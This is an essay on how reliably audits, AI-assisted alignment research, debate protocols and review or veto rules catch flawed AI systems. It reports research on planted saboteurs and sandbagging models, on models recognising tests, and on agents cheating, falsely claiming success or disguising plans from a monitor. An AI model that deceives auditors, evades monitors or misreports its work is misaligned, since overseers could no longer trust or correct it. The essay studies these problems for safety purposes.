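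In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a better result for the audits that Anthropic uses before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. There were also only three of them, and auditors who miss 63% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

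Stronger claims require more planted flaws. To be 95% confident that auditors miss fewer than 1% of planted flaws, researchers would have to plant about 300, and the auditors would have to find them all. To demonstrate the false acceptance rate of about 0.04% that the earlier illustration required, researchers would have to plant about 7,500, again with none missed.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models for larger-scale tests. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in four versions of a model, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was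 right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity helped less. In one case, such a tool pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the auditor never guessed that the model was cheating on programming tests. It had good evidence but could not think of the right hypothesis, and human reviewers face the same difficulty with an unfamiliar flaw.

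Even a strict freeze would probably leave room for this work, because planting a flaw takes little computation. One of the methods involved training a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 documents. If each document was about a thousand words long, the training took roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, or 1/500 of the approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Researchers could train and audit thousands of flawed models during a pause, as long as the rules allowed them to modify existing systems.

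### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Success in finding planted flaws may depend on how people plant them. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although all four had the same 14 behaviours. Most of the tools that helped with the easier models made the auditor worse on the hardest ones.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that the models showed their quirk about equally often. Differences in detection would then come mainly from how the quirk had been planted. They tried to identify the quirks with several methods, including an activation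 oracle, which is an AI trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods together | 41.1% |
| Training on preferred answers, mixed into the model's normal training | 10.8% |
| Imitating another model with the quirk | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model that had learned the quirk from separate training on preferred answers | 6.0% |

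The second method is the closest to how a flaw might arise by accident, and the quirks it planted were among the hardest to detect. Most of the better results also required comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted, and reviewers of a real system usually have no flawless copy. The models were small and the quirks benign, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems, but Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws that arise earlier in training to be even harder to find.

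The type of flaw also affects how often an audit finds it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in a medical setting. The auditor found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When it had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model expressed its bias in words. A high score may therefore show mainly that the models often put their planted flaws into words.

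People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and better planting cannot remove the bias this causes. The people in Yudkowsky's story could plant versions of the 18 changes they had noticed or foreseen, show that reviewers detect all of them, and still know little about the other six. Auditors in a game also know that somebody may have planted a flaw, and often what kind, so they have a reason to keep looking that reviewers of a promising proposal may lack.

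There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The deceptive models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* came from people who were trying to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody designs an accidental flaw to escape detection. A model that decides to hide its abilities might also reason about this openly, which the planted models had no need to do. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI auditor a limited budget for each investigation, and a review lasting years would not need such a tight limit. Planted flaws are still the best available measure of a review, but they are better for comparing two review methods, or for showing that one is bad, than for proving that one is good enough.

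### Tests that look like tests

An audit can also fail because the model recognises it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared automated audits with real conversations in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. The audits seemed more realistic than the real conversations in only 4.6% of comparisons, whereas audits indistinguishable from real use would win about half. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports further gains from having the model under test choose which of the auditor's possible actions looked most like real use.

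The added realism in the first study did not significantly change how often the models cheated. This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no evidence that artificial-looking audits had made the models cheat less. But a model can cheat on a programming task anywhere, whereas it can only take over when it has the chance, so a test for takeover has to convince the model that the chance is real. This will probably get harder as models become better at spotting inconsistencies.

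### Relying on many imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that no single check is reliable, and that developers may have to proceed without understanding why their alignment method works. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The essay proposes a cycle for the first AI systems with the abilities of human experts:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with existing methods.
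2. They audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel.
3. If they see a warning sign, they look for its likely cause.
4. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again.
5. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.
6. They deploy the model under monitoring, and return to step 3 if a serious warning sign appears.

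The hypothesis is that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. To evade the checks, a harmful model would have to recognise which opportunities were real and keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal activity. According to the essay, about half a dozen well-built checks should be enough for systems not much smarter than people. As an early example, it describes how Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploiting loopholes in programming tasks. The company changed the training, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

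This is an organised version of the redundancy argument against Yudkowsky, and it has the same weakness. Half a dozen checks help much less if one kind of deception defeats several of them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the decoys' odd habits misled both the people reading the models' answers and the tools for inspecting their internal activity. The essay recommends that teams who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the checks need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because the teams can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

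Anthropic also warns that repeated rounds can select for a misaligned model that evades the checks, just as repeated revision can select for flaws that critics miss. The essay suggests that an excellent set of checks might hold up through thousands of rounds, while two or three checks might fail after a few.

Needing many rounds of training is a bad sign, even if the checks stay equally good. Suppose that the checks together miss one misaligned model in 1,000 and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass is 99.9% likely to be aligned. If only one attempt in 1,000 does so, developers will need about 500 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model is only 50% likely to be aligned.

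Some warnings will also be ambiguous, because developers can't always distinguish an error from a deliberate pattern. The essay says they should respond whenever well-informed experts see a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment, but adds that how many risks they investigate should depend partly on what their competitors are doing. A pause would ease that pressure. It would also remove much of the reason for relying on bumpers alone, since the essay recommends them on the assumption that developers can't wait for a deeper understanding. During a long pause, researchers could both build the checks and work on the theory.

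Bumpers do not remove the need for a first critical try. According to the essay, both of its main assumptions will probably weaken once systems are substantially smarter than people, because existing training methods may stop working and such a system might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. The hope is that by then developers will have trustworthy AI systems of about human ability that can do much of the research needed to align their successors.

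## Checking with the help of AI

A pause on capabilities work may leave researchers with AI systems that can already run experiments, write papers and review proposals. Anthropic's hope for its bumpers depends on such systems, and Leike's 2022 plan would give them much of the work of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe:

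1. Developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. People and agents together study the next generation. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors.
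4. People delegate more of the research at each step and eventually hand over the main responsibility for it.

The plan could fail because the first agents are scheming and sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a method that works, but then researchers would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that people could end up confident in a misaligned system even if no agent sabotages anything.

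### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks have clear standards of success, so experts can agree on whether a proof is correct or a program runs. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning nobody can state exactly what makes an answer right. A fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise. People would struggle to define what a bus looks like, but they reliably recognise one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because an answer to one of these can be wrong even if people approve of it and the AI that produced it was trained on human approval.

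Alignment research has many tasks like this. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence about a powerful AI, such as results from honesty tests or from experiments on weaker models with planted flaws. Somebody has to judge how much each result shows about the powerful AI, combine many such results, and decide which lines of research deserve more effort. Even routine work involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did.

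People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find:

1. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss.
2. AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name.
3. Copies of an agent share the same weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of different people.
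4. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and nobody can keep track of how all the results depend on each other.
5. A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has yet measured how large it is. Current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. A long pause would weaken the fourth reason, since reviewers would have less need to hurry, but it would do little about the third if everyone used the same few models.

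### Ten studies with a shared assumption

A safety assessment can go wrong because one of the studies behind it is wrong. Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, the assessment can still go wrong if people combine the results as though the studies were independent.

Suppose a system is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and ten studies all give evidence that it is aligned. Suppose also that each result is three times as likely if the system is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the studies are independent, the odds that the system is aligned rise to 3^10 to 1, which leaves about a 1 in 59,000 chance that it is misaligned.

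Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, a misaligned system gets good results as often as an aligned one, so the studies reveal nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an aligned system always gets a good result. A misaligned system gets one in a third of studies if the theory is true, and in all of them if it is false. The chance of ten good results is then:

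- 1 if the system is aligned;
- 0.9 × (1/3)^10 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.100015, if it is misaligned.

Since the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the risk that the system is misaligned is:

0.100015 / (1 + 0.100015) ≈ 0.091, or about 1 in 11

The 10% in this calculation is the chance, before anyone saw the results, that the theory was false. Ten good results are about twice as likely if the theory is false, so they raise that chance to about 18%. Someone who still put it at 10% after seeing the results would calculate a risk of about 1 in 20. Both figures are thousands of times higher than 1 in 59,000.

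| Studies favouring safety | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 10.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 11 |

After five studies, adding more based on the same theory hardly reduces the risk. If the last five relied on a different theory that also had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would fall to about 1 in 94. Researchers who direct many AI agents would therefore gain more by varying the assumptions than by adding studies.

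To do this, they have to know what the assumptions are. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some dependencies appear only among groups of three or more studies. Others could arise suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. People could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to select a few key studies, but they would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which studies matter.

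*Alignment is not solved*, an essay in favour of automating alignment research, suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose lucky results and careless work, but not a false theory that every replication relied on.

### The case for AI researchers

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that such an AI cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. Anyone who thinks people could eventually align a superintelligence by themselves should therefore expect them to build this AI first, and then to align a superintelligence faster with its help.

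Like Wentworth, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who cannot check the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do good work. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to, so they have to check its output more thoroughly or learn more about how it works.

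People can check the work by dividing it into smaller parts and using other AIs as critics. Carlsmith admits this may have limits, because a large team of untrained people probably could not evaluate new string theory research even with such help. Researchers can also evaluate the process that produced the work. They can study whether an AI that behaves well on tasks they can check also behaves well on tasks they can't, and they can inspect its internal activity. They could also train an AI to imitate a trusted researcher and test how close the imitation is.

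How well people can evaluate research also depends on its subject. Evaluation is easiest when a single number measures progress. It is harder in experimental science, but scientists have a good record of settling disputes with further experiments. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Much alignment research is experimental, so he expects that AIs can safely do a great deal of it, including experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics will also have commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems.

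He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. He still thinks restraint on capabilities is extremely important, because even very good AI researchers might not have enough time.

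A critic doubted that experiments make research so easy to evaluate, and gave an example from neuroscience. Two methods of measuring how quickly cells reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, gave about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only produce the same two numbers. According to the critic, one method actually measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that once an AI had suggested this explanation, people could test it. The critic answered that people can check an AI's claim that a study has overlooked something, but not its claim that the study has overlooked nothing. Reviewers who accept an alignment proposal face the same difficulty.

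### Success on failures that people can measure

Experiments in 2026 support Carlsmith's optimism about research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton described an agent that reduced models' sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and vulnerability to one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training).

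Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model. Each copy would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the copies. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

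The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The leading method for each failure also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average proposal from experienced human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

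Another trial resembled the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, training on its best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

In these experiments, people had already done what Bowkis and colleagues consider the hardest part of the work. They had chosen the failures, decided which benchmarks measured them and defined what counted as success. The agents then had to increase a number, and did not have to judge whether good scores on ten failures mean that a model is safe to use. According to the study, a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

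The study also found that methods optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. The researchers could discover this because they had other benchmarks to test the methods on. They have no such test for how a superintelligence would behave if it could take over.

The agents' methods were also less varied than you would expect from their number. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the published literature. If that literature shared a mistake, most of the methods would probably repeat it.

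Researchers also cannot assume that there will be no sabotage. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Another copy of the model that had cheated, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed which cases counted as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but the company says this may not be true of future models.

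### Failure on open-ended questions

AI agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

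The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. One question was how to detect when a model for analysing tables was receiving data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that inferred safety from a few successful tests would make a similar mistake.

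The AI reviewers did better than the AI researchers. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But it listed these alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

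Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. To find out, researchers would have to give it good papers too, just as an auditing game needs harmless decoys.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Better papers would not necessarily be safer to rely on. Experts noticed the flaws in these two, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that convinces experts but is wrong.

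Researchers could study that danger during a pause. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a kind of auditing game for research papers, in which an agent hides errors and the auditors have AI assistance. They also suggest giving agents questions that people answered too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data.

### Debate between AI systems

An AI reviewer might be more useful if it had an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and developers use these decisions to train both AIs. They hoped that a person could settle a narrow dispute without understanding the whole subject.

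*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. An opposing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects to one step, which uses code from a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company has installed. A person can check this without reading the rest of the program.

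A critic who always knows which half of the remaining steps contains a mistake can narrow a dispute over a million-step argument to a single step in about twenty rounds.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the reasoning an AI uses to reach an answer may be short, while the version a person could check is far too long to write out. An honest AI critic can therefore be sure of its own answer, and so know that its opponent's long argument for a different one is wrong, without being able to find the mistake.

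Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how this happened in experiments with human debaters and judges. On the physics questions they studied, a dishonest debater could construct an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no sign of where it was. They call these obfuscated arguments, and illustrate them with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is known to have prime factors, although nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and divides the claim into two parts:

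- it has no prime factor below some number X;
- it has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater can use a standard test to show that factors exist, so at least one part must be false. But to know which part to attack, the honest debater would have to find out where a factor lies. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater can divide each range again, and nearly every smaller claim will be true.

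A judge might find this example suspicious, since finding factors is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found it much harder to tell honest from dishonest arguments about physics. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct. One debater says that a serious mistake is unlikely, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. If one step in a thousand is false and the judge can check ten at random, the judge has only a 1% chance of finding it.

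The judge cannot reject every argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest critic can make the same vague accusation against a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for them to search it for a single mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments.

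### The prover–estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the mistake. It works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probabilities that these claims are true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
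4. She breaks that claim down in turn, and Bob estimates the new claims.
5. They continue until they reach something that a person can judge.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large. Before the last round, the scoring checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent from one round to the next. In the last round, it compares his estimate with a person's judgement.

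Suppose Alice's argument depends on four claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true but says they are not all true, so her conclusion fails. If Alice picks one of the true claims, Bob's estimate is only 25 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error will be at most about 6 points. She can't gain much because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

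Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win this game against any Bob if her argument meets certain conditions. They also proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument does not meet them, using only somewhat more computing power than she does. Alice may lose with a correct argument that does not meet the conditions, in which case a useful answer is rejected but no false one is approved.

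One condition is that Alice can correctly judge every smaller claim that might come up. Another is that the argument is stable, so that small errors about the claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies favour the drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 claims that must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 100. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 for an argument as stable as the drug example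 and one in 100 million for the chain.

The computing power Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of claims Alice divides each step into. Its formula contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each step has few claims.

The proof also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly. In the example of the ten studies, a debate might narrow down to whether their shared theory is true. If people were confident in a false theory, the debate would reward the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue that existing forms of debate still cannot combine correlated, uncertain evidence well enough for a safety assessment. Another reader praised the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated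 arguments are.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and corrected it. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the paper first appeared.

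## How review and veto rules catch or miss flaws

Reviewers of an alignment proposal, whether people or AI systems, will often disagree, so somebody needs a rule for turning their opinions into a decision. The choice of rule can change how many flawed proposals get through, even if the reviewers stay the same.

### Counting objections

Suppose that five reviewers examine a proposal independently. Each objects to a flawed proposal with probability 30% and to a sound one with probability 10%. If each of them has a veto, meaning the power to block the proposal without needing the others to agree, it passes only when nobody objects. The chance that they block it is:

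- 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, if the proposal is flawed;
- 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, if it is sound.

Under majority rule, at least three of the five have to object. Three reviewers can do so in ten different combinations and four reviewers in five, so the chance of blocking a flawed proposal is:

10 × 0.3^3 × 0.7^2 + 5 × 0.3^4 × 0.7 + 0.3^5 ≈ 0.16

The same calculation gives about 1% for a sound proposal. The last column of the table shows how much a pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound.

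| Objections needed to block | Flawed proposals blocked | Sound proposals blocked | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any reviewer can veto) | 83% | 41% | × 3.5 |
| 2 | 47% | 8% | × 1.7 |
| 3 (majority rule) | 16% | 1% | × 1.2 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.05% | × 1.03 |

A pass from a single reviewer would multiply the odds that a proposal is sound by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so a pass from a majority of five is weaker evidence than a pass from one. Majority rule works well when each reviewer is right more than half the time, but these reviewers miss 70% of flaws, so adding more of them makes it worse at catching flaws. With 25 reviewers, it would block only about 2% of flawed proposals.

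Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this kind of trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, comparing hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one decision-maker can approve it. With two of the reviewers above, a hierarchy would block 51% of flawed proposals and 19% of sound ones, while a polyarchy would block 9% of flawed proposals and 1% of sound ones. Neither is always better, because a hierarchy accepts fewer flawed proposals but rejects more sound ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees and asked how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each evaluation takes resources.

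For alignment, whether vetoes work better than majority rule depends on how common flawed proposals are. In the earlier illustration, 960 of 1,000 proposals were flawed and 40 were sound. Replacing majority rule with individual vetoes would stop about 642 more flawed proposals and 16 more sound ones, or 40 flawed proposals for each sound one. If flawed and sound proposals were equally common, it would stop fewer than two flawed proposals for each sound one. Even with vetoes, only 13% of the proposals that passed in the illustration would be sound, up from 4% before review, so approval by five reviewers this weak cannot justify using a proposal under any voting rule.

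### When reviewers share a blind spot

In theory, a large enough panel could make up for weak reviewers. If 100 reviewers voted and 20 objections were enough to block a proposal, the panel would stop about 99% of flawed proposals and only 0.2% of sound ones. Sah (1991) compares this to a theorem about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each part has some ability to do its job, the machine can be made completely reliable, but only with an infinite number of parts, so Sah did not think the theorem was much use for designing organisations.

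The 99% also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the flawed proposals have visible flaws, to which each reviewer objects with probability 50%. The other half have hidden flaws, and reviewers object to them only 10% of the time, exactly as they do to sound proposals. The average is still 30%, but the results change:

| Panel and rule | Flawed proposals blocked if errors are independent | Flawed proposals blocked if half have hidden flaws |
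|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, any can veto | 83% | 69% |
| 100 reviewers, 20 objections block | 99% | 50% |

The large panel stops nearly every visible flaw and almost no hidden ones. The small panel blocks 41% of proposals with hidden flaws, but only because its members raise mistaken objections, as they would to a sound proposal. If proposers can answer those objections and resubmit, most of that protection disappears. Five reviewers who always agreed would be no better than one. They would block 30% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones under any rule in the first table.

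### The most optimistic and the most pessimistic

A pause can also fail because too many people have the power to end it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each makes an independent estimate of its value. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it is worthwhile, so the most optimistic estimate decides. If each agent has probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents takes it is:

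1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that an action's true value is −1 and that agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one acts wrongly about half the time, and with five, 58% of the time. Five governments that could each end a pause on their own would face this problem even if all five were unselfish and equally careful.

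The same problem arises in reverse when any one agent can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. If a good proposal has a true value of +1 and five agents can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

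They suggest several remedies. The agents can share their evidence before anyone decides, although they may still disagree afterwards. Each agent can also be more cautious about acting alone. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 with two agents or 1 with four. Finally, the agents can accept a majority vote, which keeps extreme estimates from deciding the outcome and reduces shared bias as long as the agents' biases are at least partly independent.

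Applied equally to approvals and vetoes, this advice would make a lone reviewer reluctant to use a veto. But the two are less alike in an alignment review than in the model because, as Leike pointed out, a mistaken rejection is easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. If most proposals are flawed, a pessimistic reviewer is also more likely to be right than in a model that starts with even odds. Both differences favour requiring wide agreement to end a pause and much less to continue one.

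Excluding some people from a vote can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be unable to take an action because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out biases the result towards those who liked the idea. A vote among companies able to build superintelligence would be biased in this way, since a company that thought the project too dangerous would probably not be among them.

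Lone dissenters can also be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that people who defied their contemporaries may have done more good than harm historically. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject their principle. In a review, dissenters can do much of this good without the power to decide, if they can publish their objections and the proposal's authors have to answer them.

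### Refusing without an objection

All of these rules count objections. A veto that requires a reviewer to name a flaw cannot stop a proposal whose flaw nobody has noticed, no matter how many people hold a veto. Reviewers can stop such a proposal without finding the flaw if the rule is to refuse every proposal that lacks a positive case. They then only have to notice that the evidence is too weak to rule out a flaw.

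In 1960, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to review evidence of a drug's safety before it went on sale. One of the first applications she reviewed was for thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* explains that a drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey wrote to the manufacturer, William S. Merrell, on 10 November 1960 that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

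When Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, she did not yet know of any harm to babies. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes an application that relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed that it claimed the drug had no lethal dose, which he said was true of no other substance. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients, and asked the company for more information. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* dates the discovery that thalidomide caused severe birth defects to about a year after her refusal. Thousands of babies were affected worldwide, but the drug never went on sale in the United States.

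Kelsey's reasons became more specific as the review went on. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of 26 September 1961, in which she told the company she was concerned about a possible effect on the fetus. By then she suspected the right kind of harm but could not have proved it. The rule still allowed her to refuse approval, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. It did not protect some American women who received thalidomide in trials, as The World (2013) reports. A pause that exempts research could have a similar gap.

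On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints, allowing hot gas to escape. The worst leak past the rings had come on the coldest earlier launch, but another had happened on a warm day, so the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to require proof that it was safe.

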